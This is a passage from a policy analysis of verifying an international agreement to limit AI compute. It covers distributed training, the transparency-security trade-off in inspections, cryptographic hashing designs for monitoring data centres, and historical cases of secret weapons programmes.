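This is limited comfort, because a single H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about ten seconds, and a secret run of 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP is in the range where the estimated savings are large. Those estimates are uncertain, since Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated from there.

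*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older design to the transformer used in today's language models. If future progress comes in similar jumps, a treaty that lowers its compute limits by a fixed amount each year could be too strict for a long time and then suddenly too loose.

### Many small sites

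The other technical change lets a developer split a large training run between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s. Inspectors can look for very large data centres if all the chips have to be in one place, but they have to look for much smaller ones if the run can be split between 20 sites with 5,000 chips each.

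Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training that one developer distributes across several clusters from decentralised training, in which a community of participants contributes hardware. A secret state programme would presumably choose the first, since recruiting participants could expose it. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. These models are small next to frontier models, but the paper warns that if the trend continues, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

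*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that distributing training about triples its cost at one scale and becomes less efficient as the run grows, but that large distributed runs are no longer ruled out. Export controls remain relevant, as Kryś and colleagues stress, because a distributed programme still needs chips.

### Freezing chips or freezing algorithms

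Growth in compute and progress in software can compound. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, and published research also makes each chip four times as effective every year, in line with Amodei's figure. A cheat's effective compute then grows 16-fold a year, or doubles every three months. Gan finds that compute growth at this rate brings the end of the agreement forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The comparison is rough, because better algorithms don't help every part of research equally.

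An agreement could try to stop the growth of either software or compute. *Plan A* mostly holds back software while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses an estimate that every tenfold increase in compute would make an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040, which would no longer leave months to respond.

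*Plan A* relies on a drastic threat to prevent this. Each power would put nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that either would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between racing and losing both countries' data centres, which would do enormous and immediate damage to its own economy. Gan's credibility problem applies here too, and the response is more expensive.

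Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of banning new chips and chip factories at first while letting software advance slowly. In Gan's model, deterrence would then no longer weaken over time, because a secret programme started in the third year would have no more compute than one started in the first. AI 2040 co-author Thomas Larsen agrees that the plan would be easier to enforce if it limited compute instead of algorithms.

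The drawback is that new algorithms leak to hidden programmes much more easily than new chips do. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute, and designing legal software and hardware together so that the software runs badly on other chips. Nobody has shown that either would work against a state. Forethought also argues for starting with a ban on new chips because it is easier to reverse, since governments can build more data centres if they come to trust their inspectors, but will be very reluctant to destroy existing ones if they lose that trust.

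## Why might an honest state refuse inspection?

A government with nothing forbidden to hide may still refuse inspection, because inspectors who come to count chips can also learn which military projects share the building, where the power supply is vulnerable and how advanced the engineers are. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, that it is the main obstacle to agreements to limit arms.

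### When is a deal possible?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm and state A watches it. In each round the two divide something worth 1, and they discount payoffs by a factor of δ per round. B can also spend an amount a each round on a weapons programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A learns of the attempt with probability τ. At first A has only satellites and spies. If B admits inspectors, τ rises, but what they learn may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen B's.

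If A expects B to arm, it may respond with sanctions, an arms race or war, all of which waste resources that a deal would save. Let S be the total saving, and let D be how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if the deal collapsed before it had them. A deal without inspection is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλD − a

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating. S is the most A can offer for compliance, and B loses S if the programme succeeds or A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain from the weapons minus the cost of trying.

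As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.95 and the total payoff over all rounds is 20. An arms race would leave A with 14 and B with 5, so a deal would preserve the remaining 1. New weapons would raise B's payoff from 5 to 10, but each attempt to build them lowers it by 0.3 and has a 10% chance of success. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.3 = 0.175, and a deal requires A to have at least a 9.4% chance of detecting an attempt in each round. If satellites and spies give A only a 5% chance, no deal is possible unless B lets A see more.

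Opening up adds another condition. A must not learn so much that it would rather start a conflict than keep the deal, and B must not prefer to expel the inspectors and arm openly. Let W be A's payoff from a conflict while B is open, and E what B can expect from the next round on if it expels the inspectors and tries to arm. The deal has to be worth at least as much as these alternatives together:

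1 + δW − a + δE ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

In the example E is 5.5, so W can be at most 14.8. It was already 14 before the inspectors came, so it can rise by only 0.8. The table shows which levels of detection satisfy both conditions, assuming that B loses whatever A gains.

| What A gains in a conflict from each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Chance of detection at which a deal is possible |
|---|---|
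| Nothing | 9.4% or more |
| 0.2 | 11% to 46% |
| 0.4 | 13% to 25% |
| 2 | None |

If inspection reveals only whether B is arming, some level of openness always makes a deal possible, however tempting the weapons are. With perfect monitoring, A would respond to cheating as it would to arming without a deal, so A loses nothing by signing. But if inspections reveal too much else about B, any visit thorough enough to reassure A would also tempt A to exploit what it learned.

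In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman add that without a deal, state B refuses inspectors even though both sides know it will try to arm. It does so to protect its position in a conflict, and would refuse even if it had no programme to conceal.

Some of the model's assumptions probably make deals look easier than they would be for AI. In the model, successful arming becomes public at once because B wants to use it as leverage, but a state with a secret lead in AI might exploit it quietly. The model also assumes that monitoring has no financial cost and never produces false alarms.

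### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, and outsiders learned of it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

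Inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, was also responsible for his personal safety. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

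Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough enough inspections could have established whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, since American investigators did so after the invasion. But those investigators were working in an occupied country. Their success shows that full transparency was technically possible, but not that Saddam could have survived it.

An honest state might refuse inspection to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, in full view of foreign spies, so the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have been harder to check, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production and conscription gave countries reserves that could quickly enlarge an army. Inspectors would have had to look closely at a country's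 defences, and Britain refused because its own were so weak. Its stocks of war material had run down, and ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government today could likewise refuse a chip count because it has fewer working chips than its rivals think.

Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could instead have banned the making of any motor vehicles. Outsiders could have checked such a ban without having to distinguish bomber factories from airliner factories, but it would have done too much harm to the civilian economy. A ban on all new AI chips, which Forethought leans towards, has the same advantage and would also harm the civilian economy, though less severely.

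Both superpowers recognised the trade-off during the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed verifying a ban on intermediate-range missiles with inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

The second round of talks produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which gave inspectors a much narrower task. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were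 resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

These cases support the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other explanations remain possible. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and stresses the role of political upheaval. In this account, a state that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement. If a change in the rival's politics makes the state less sure, it may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. The INF Treaty fits this account too, since Gorbachev was new to power and the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan. If Vaynman is right, better ways to protect secrets may not be enough to bring about an agreement between two states that are each sure the other is hiding chips.

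### Is AI in the dead zone?

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and asked how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology is integrated into armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely integrated, a close look reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

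Some technologies changed category over time, so the table covers 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreements protect secrets by limiting inspections or relying on intelligence |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can often accept | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: the "dead zone" |

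Long-range missiles show how a technology can become easier to control. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted inspections to tell them apart, the Soviet Union refused, and talks on a freeze failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that success. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered independently of the satellites.

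Civilian and military spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell apart in the 1970s as satellites and other craft took on more tasks of both kinds. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it, for example, could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and three rounds of talks failed. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

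Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Inspectors would have to look inside a system to tell whether it was military, and governments would refuse because similar software will run much of their economies and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

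That verdict covers AI systems, not the chips they run on. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons in themselves. They think most of the omitted technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, which would be a bad sign for chip counting. But what inspectors need to distinguish depends on the rule they are enforcing. If a treaty caps the total number of AI chips in a country, inspectors don't need to know whether a chip serves a bank or an army. They only have to recognise AI chips and find them, which is fairly easy in large clusters. That would put large-scale chip counting closer to warships and aircraft, where states have reached agreements with restricted inspections.

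The advantage of counting chips disappears when the rule limits what the chips are used for. To enforce a ban on large training runs, inspectors have to distinguish training from permitted work on identical chips, in buildings that intelligence agencies may also use. The advantage also shrinks when the cap is so low that enough chips to break it would fit in an ordinary building. Counting chips can therefore take an agreement out of the dead zone, but only if the agreement limits the number of chips and the limit is high.

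Daley reaches a similar view, placing large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects that arms control relies on counting and capping, which doesn't suit a general-purpose technology where states compete over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a better argument against counting AI systems than against counting chips, which are one of those inputs. But it does suggest that states will be reluctant to accept a cap, because a cap would restrict their whole economies.

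### What does a refusal prove?

If honest states always admitted inspectors, a refusal would prove that a state was cheating. The table shows how much weaker that evidence becomes when some honest states also refuse. In the table, the rival initially puts the chance that the state is honest at 60%, and every cheating state refuses.

| Share of honest states that refuse | Chance that a state that refuses is honest |
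|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 60% |

In the last row, honest and cheating states both refuse, so the rival learns nothing from a refusal. This helps a cheat, which can give the same reasons for refusing as an honest state. Washington mistakenly read Iraq's refusals as if the first row applied. Accepting inspection would still be good evidence of honesty, but fewer states would accept.

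The table also shows that if better protection for secrets cut the share of honest states that refuse from half to a tenth, the chance that a refusing state is honest would fall from 43% to 13%. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, by the verification researcher Naci Cankaya, argues that when checks bring no significant risk, "refusal is a confession". This holds if the inspected state believes that the checks are safe, but a government that suspects a hidden flaw in its rival's equipment has an honest reason to refuse, even if the equipment is flawless.

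Some honest states may refuse inspection because they benefit from a rival's doubt about whether they are armed. In Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's model (*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, 2008), a small power can turn away inspectors to keep a large one unsure whether it has weapons. Suppose the large power would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed state but lose 40 if that state turned out to be armed. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of weapons is below 20%. An unarmed state that its rival considers 30% likely to be armed is therefore safe until inspectors prove that it has no weapons. In the model, ambiguity can substitute for real weapons, so it reduces the incentive to acquire them.

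Many people have explained Saddam's ambiguity about his weapons as an attempt to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. Ambiguity would also be risky under a compute agreement, because a rival that suspects a hidden programme may restart its own or sabotage the suspected site. Deterrence seems most plausible as a motive for a weak state that fears an attack more than a race.

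### Does better monitoring make agreement easier?

Daley warns that improvements in monitoring can make agreement harder. The AI tools that find a forbidden training run in a data centre's records could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored records with the tools available in ten years. If it therefore restricts the data, it leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the inspected government even more reluctant.

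In the earlier example, if better analysis doubled what A gained in a conflict from each 10-point rise in the chance of detection, from 0.2 to 0.4, the range of workable inspections would shrink from 11–46% to 13–25%. But the same tools could also help A watch from outside. If they raised the chance of detection through satellites and spies from 5% to 10%, the two states could agree without any inspections. Daley does not measure either effect, so it is unclear which would be larger. The answer probably differs between large sites, which satellites can already find, and the work inside them, which satellites cannot see.

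How much assurance to demand is partly a political choice, as it was in the 1963 talks on inspection numbers. Daley takes another example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and escape notice. Daley expects similar arguments about compute, and expects that some demands for better checks will really be meant to block the agreement.

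In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, likewise advise AI researchers to avoid worst-case thinking about verification. They say that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. In the example where each 10 percentage points of detection give A 0.2, a government that insisted on a 50% chance of detection in every round would rule out an agreement that could work at 15%. A demanding standard may still be justified if one undetected breach could be decisive, because a chance of detection that deters most governments may not stop a determined one.

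### Checking a claim without seeing the data

A state might avoid much of the trade-off by answering the inspector's question without revealing anything else. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, argues that cryptography makes this possible. A human inspector sees and remembers whatever is in the room, but both sides can examine a program line by line beforehand to confirm that it will report only what they have agreed. The inspector's tests can also stay secret, so the operator cannot prepare for them.

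These methods often rely on a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An operator can therefore commit to a record without revealing it by handing over the record's hash. If the operator later shows an inspector an altered version, its hash won't match the original one.

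Cankaya's draft design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a complete system in which no confidential data leave the operator's site, even in encrypted form. Devices on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers hash all the data that pass through. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed computer system inside its own facility.

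The sealed system contains two sets of computers, one trusted by each side. Both sets recalculate the hashes to confirm that the operator has supplied the original data. They then rerun the recorded job, as in compute accounting, and check whether it broke any rules, for example by training a model when the operator had declared only that it was running one. If the two sets agree that the checks passed, the verifier learns little more than which hashes passed. If they disagree, no result leaves the system and an investigation begins.

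Under Cankaya's design, neither side has to trust the other's chips, which matters because tampering can be almost impossible to detect. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The design therefore relies on simple optical parts that both sides can examine. A splitter in the cable gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier's device sends out, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that they carry no other information. One-way links prevent data from leaking back along the cable.

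A little information still gets out. For example, the verifier's computer could deliberately give a wrong answer, and the verifier would learn one bit about the secret data from the resulting disagreement. Cankaya proposes limiting how many such faults the operator has to tolerate. The number of hashes may also indicate how busy the site is, and Daley worries about indirect clues of this kind. Daley proposes measuring the leakage and letting the inspected state audit what the verifier collects and keeps, but accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

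### How ready are these checks?

Some of the technology is already in use for less sensitive work. Recent Nvidia chips support *confidential computing*, in which the hardware keeps data hidden even while processing them. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which organisations jointly inspected a program, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. For that, the two sides would need much stronger hardware and a secure, neutral data centre that both oversee. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that data centres could be verified within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

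Cankaya's system is still only a design. It is meant to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. But the draft does not settle how the two sides would tell a technical fault from an attempt to cheat, or how they would install the equipment securely. Training a model is also harder to monitor than using one, because the devices would have to cover a much larger group of servers or capture the heavy traffic between them.

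The field is moving quickly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) set out the method for hashing a data centre's traffic in April, and more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Cankaya has since called the second version of the draft outdated, because zero-knowledge proofs now look usable sooner than expected. These proofs show mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data, and they could replace much of the sealed system.

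Governments would still have to convince themselves that the methods work. Daley points out that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear tests before states adopted them in the 1996 test-ban treaty. An AI agreement could not wait that long.

Even a perfect system of this kind would protect secrets only at declared facilities. To find out whether a military base contains a hidden cluster, someone has to get close to the base, because there are no hashes to check. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, but a state may fear that its rival's spies will infiltrate it, as happened in Iraq. A narrower check, such as a meter on the base's power line, would reveal less than a visit but could still show when the base was preparing for something.

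Negotiators may be tempted to exempt military sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice on the grounds that Iran might have rejected anything more intrusive and that imperfect monitoring can be enough. The same exemption would be harder to defend in a compute agreement, because 10,000 chips would fit in a warehouse on a base and would be easier to move there than a reactor.

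## What did past secret weapons programmes cost, and were they deterred?

Governments have often hidden weapons programmes from one another, and this history provides some evidence on whether the cost of hiding deters them. The best record concerns nuclear weapons. *Seeking the Bomb* (Narang, 2022) identifies 29 states that seriously considered or sought them, and sorts their efforts into four strategies. *Hedging* means preparing the technology but stopping short of a weapon. *Sprinting* means building one openly, as fast as possible. In *sheltered pursuit*, a great power tolerates the programme and keeps others from interfering, as the United States did for Pakistan in the 1980s. *Hiding* means working in secret until the weapon is finished and nobody can prevent it.

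In Narang's theory, a state hides its nuclear weapons programme if it faces a serious threat, has no ally formally committed to its defence, and has leaders who agree on building the bomb. Other states must also be able to stop it by force or sanctions, and it must have no great power that would shield it. The theory fits 40 of the 46 strategies Narang records (some states changed strategy). Switzer (2024), reviewing Narang's book, calls the theory a heuristic, not a testable statistical model. One of his objections is that it covers states that already want the bomb, usually because of a threat, and then uses whether they face a threat to explain their strategy.

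Ten states tried to develop nuclear weapons in secret, but only South Africa built a bomb that way. Pakistan hid its programme during the 1970s but finished it under American protection. No state that openly raced to build a bomb, or that had a major power's protection, failed.

If the United States or China cheated on a compute agreement, the discouraging success rate of one in ten probably wouldn't apply. The ten states that hid programmes were all weaker than the states that wanted to stop them, which is why they hid them. A great power caught with a secret data centre would be in a much stronger position than Syria, whose hidden reactor Israel bombed in 2007.

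### Programmes that secrecy slowed

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which required it to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and in September Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to pursue a bomb in secret. They were not to seek foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, and they wanted facilities too small to attract attention.

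Narang argues that these restrictions pushed them into poor methods of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 to the level a bomb needs. They worked on gaseous diffusion from 1982 to mid-1987, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Their main effort was on calutrons, magnetic separators that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb. A 1991 article, *The high-stakes shell game Iraq has played*, describes these as old, expensive and energy-intensive.

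By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% and about 685 grams enriched to 3%, according to Iraqi declarations reported in the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Together they contained about 67 grams of uranium-235. The IAEA's threshold for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so nearly ten years of work had produced less than 0.3% of that amount, at too low an enrichment for a weapon.

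However, output would probably have risen steeply. An assessment reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimated that the first device made from Iraq's own uranium would have been ready no earlier than late 1992. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, refers to large amounts of bomb material by the mid-1990s.

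The programme had ten major nuclear installations and more than 20 factories that made equipment and materials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The often-repeated estimate that it cost $10 billion in total rests on thin evidence. It is also unclear how much of the delay secrecy caused. Two other scholars, Jacques Hymans and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, put more weight on how badly Saddam's regime managed large scientific projects.

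Iraq did its secret work in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting, yet the world learned the extent of that work only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In June 1991, Iraqi authorities still kept an inspection team out of some sites (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). On 7 July, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq's foreign minister sent the United Nations an account of what he called a peaceful programme. Inspectors then disabled the equipment, and sanctions continued. Those sanctions had begun in response to the invasion, so Iraq is a poor example of a state that others punished because they had detected its programme.

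Iran is a better example. It also belonged to the NPT, and Narang dates its hiding to 1987–2003. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a site at Natanz where Iran was building halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The rules that then applied to Iran required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the construction may not have been a breach, but Iran's undeclared uranium imports and centrifuge tests were breaches.

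Iran then built a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Fordow was much better protected than Natanz but had room for only about 3,000 centrifuges, 6% as many as Natanz. Iran has not published a reliable cost or staff figure for either site.

Punishment was slow but severe. The United Nations first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after Natanz was exposed. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by more than a million barrels a day, worth roughly $40 billion a year at the time. Iran kept enriching uranium anyway, accepted limits in a 2015 deal, and exceeded them after the United States withdrew. American bombers struck both sites in June 2025.

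Whether exposure deterred Iran depends on what one thinks it was trying to do. Narang regards its move from hiding to hedging in 2003 as a success for non-proliferation. But the invasion of Iraq that year could also explain the change, and American intelligence was slow to recognise it. In 2005 it had high confidence that Iran was determined to build a weapon, and in 2007 it reversed that view, as Margoev (2025) recalls in *How long would it take Iran to build a nuclear weapon?*

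Germany avoided inspectors in the 1920s by moving its forbidden work abroad. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from producing aircraft, armoured vehicles, submarines and chemical weapons. An Allied commission was to enforce these terms inside Germany, according to the historian Ian Johnson. In late 1920 the army's chief, Hans von Seeckt, set up an office for cooperation with Soviet Russia, which had plenty of space for secret factories that the commission could not reach, according to HistoryNet. Germany used four secret bases there between 1922 and 1933. The aircraft maker Junkers moved 1,300 employees to a plant near Moscow, according to *German-Soviet cooperation*, a weak source. No reliable total for staff or money exists.

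The arrangement became public in December 1926 through the press and a speech in the German parliament. The German government fell, but the Allies withdrew their inspectors the following month, and the cooperation continued.

Secrecy kept this programme small. The main build-up came under Hitler, when arms spending rose from 1% of national income in 1933 to 20% in 1938, as Moorhouse describes in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*. Yet War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* argues that the Russian bases had a decisive effect on the origins of the Second World War, above all through the technology developed there. Germany only needed to keep enough expertise to build an air force quickly once nobody was willing to stop it. A government could follow the same pattern by running a small secret AI project and later seizing the country's declared chips. It could also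 put its hidden cluster in a country outside the agreement.

### Programmes that secrecy barely affected

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, months after its leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme. The University of Maryland's security studies centre, CISSM, notes that an earlier British draft had provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision. The programme was in breach from 1975, when the treaty came into force.

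The Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest and most sophisticated in history, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In testimony published as *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the historian Milton Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, which belonged to three ministries and to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also developed vaccines. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* cites accounts of 30,000 people at Biopreparat and another 10,000 under the defence ministry. Reliable budgets are lacking, but secrecy can hardly have been a serious obstacle to a programme this large. Civilian medicine gave it cover, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the facilities.

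An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not get strong evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

This gives a rough check on the earlier estimates of how often insiders talk. If 40,000 people worked on the programme from 1975 to 1989, there was one senior defector in over half a million person-years. Even if the average staff was half that size, the rate is about one in 300,000 per person per year, far below the more pessimistic rate of one in 10,000 used earlier. At that rate, a secret AI programme with 1,000 staff would produce one senior defector every 300 years on average. The Soviet case is an unfavourable one for detection, because Soviet citizens could rarely leave the country and many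 of the staff probably didn't know what their work was for. But a state that hides a forbidden programme can impose similar conditions.

In May 1990 the United States and Britain protested privately to the Soviet Union about its biological weapons programme. The Soviet reply was false, and a deputy foreign minister told the officer who delivered it that "none of what is written here is true", according to slides from the University of Maryland (2019). No sanctions followed. Both governments wanted good relations with Gorbachev, and the United States later helped pay for civilian work for former weapons scientists. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) reports that neither government ever obtained clear evidence that Gorbachev had succeeded in ending the programme.

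South Africa is the only hider that succeeded. It joined the NPT only in July 1991, so building its bombs before then did not violate the treaty, and inspectors had no right to see its enrichment plant. It began the pilot plant in 1971, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Sources disagree about when the work became a weapons programme. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* cites American intelligence, which dated the change to 1973, and former president F. W. de Klerk, who dated it to 1974. Narang counts the programme as a success by 1979.

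De Klerk put the cost of South Africa's programme at about 800 million rand, roughly half a billion dollars, which was a small part of the defence budget over those years. By the earlier estimate, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost four times as much every year. The National Interest's *How South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons (And Then Gave Them Up)* explains that South Africa enriched its uranium by a method less efficient and more costly than the usual ones. But at its peak, the programme needed material for only one or two bombs a year.

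Outsiders suspected South Africa's nuclear weapons programme even though it was secret. In 1977 Soviet and American satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and foreign pressure stopped the test but not the programme. Kelley (2020), who worked on IAEA inspections, writes that most analysts in the 1980s assumed the weapons programme existed. But suspicion does not deter a state if no response follows.

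De Klerk ordered the destruction of six finished weapons and a partly built seventh in February 1990, but announced this only in March 1993. South Africa was rewarded with membership of two groups of nuclear supplier states, which it joined in 1993 and 1995, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The IAEA took until August 1994 to confirm the dismantlement, and South African History Online notes that the destruction of programme records had complicated the accounting.

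| Programme | From start to exposure | Effect of concealment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | 6 years (1920–26) | Kept it small and abroad | Inspectors left |
| Soviet biological weapons | 18 years (1971–89) | Little | Private protests |
| Iraqi enrichment | 10 years (1981–91) | Probably slowed it | Disarmament; existing sanctions continued |
| Iranian enrichment | 15 years (1987–2002); 2 to 3 for Fordow | Limited the size of Fordow | Sanctions after four years, later bombing |
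| South African bomb | 3 years to the test site, 19 to the admission (1974–93) | Little | Membership of supplier groups |

The cost of concealment did not prevent any of the five programmes. Iran and, with the qualification above, Iraq suffered heavily after exposure. Five selected cases can't establish a rate, but suppose a government concluded from them that it had a two-in-five chance of punishment if caught. With a gain of 100, a concealment cost of 10 and a punishment of 200, the detection probability needed to deter it would be 50%, compared with 30% if punishment were certain.

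### How long does hiding last?

There seems to be no systematic estimate of how long secret weapons programmes ran before they were detected. Narang's dates for the ten nuclear hiders are the nearest substitute.

| State | Years of hiding | Length |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1970–74 | 4 |
| South Africa | 1974–79 | 5 |
| Algeria | 1986–92 | 6 |
| Pakistan | 1972–79 | 7 |
| Syria | 2000–07 | 7 |
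| Iraq | 1981–91 | 10 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974–87 | 13 |
| Taiwan | 1974–88 | 14 |
| Iran | 1987–2003 | 16 |
| Libya | 1981–2003 | 22 |

The programmes hid for about ten years on average, with a median of eight and a half. These figures don't measure time to detection, because South Africa stopped hiding once it had a bomb, Pakistan once it had American protection, and Taiwan only after the United States had caught it a second time.

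If we nevertheless treat ten years as the average time to detection, with an equal chance each month, others would have about a 9% chance of finding a programme in its first year. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, deterrence initially required a 32% chance of detection within 12 months. Detection would therefore have to be about four times as fast as this record suggests. Secret nuclear programmes also took many years to finish, which gave others time to find them. An AI programme that took only one or two years would not give them that time.

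A secret weapons programme may be discovered too late to stop it. The United States discovered Israel's Dimona reactor more than five years after Israel had committed itself to a nuclear option. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues that discovery a year or two earlier might have ended the project, because Washington could have pressed Israel's French and Norwegian suppliers.

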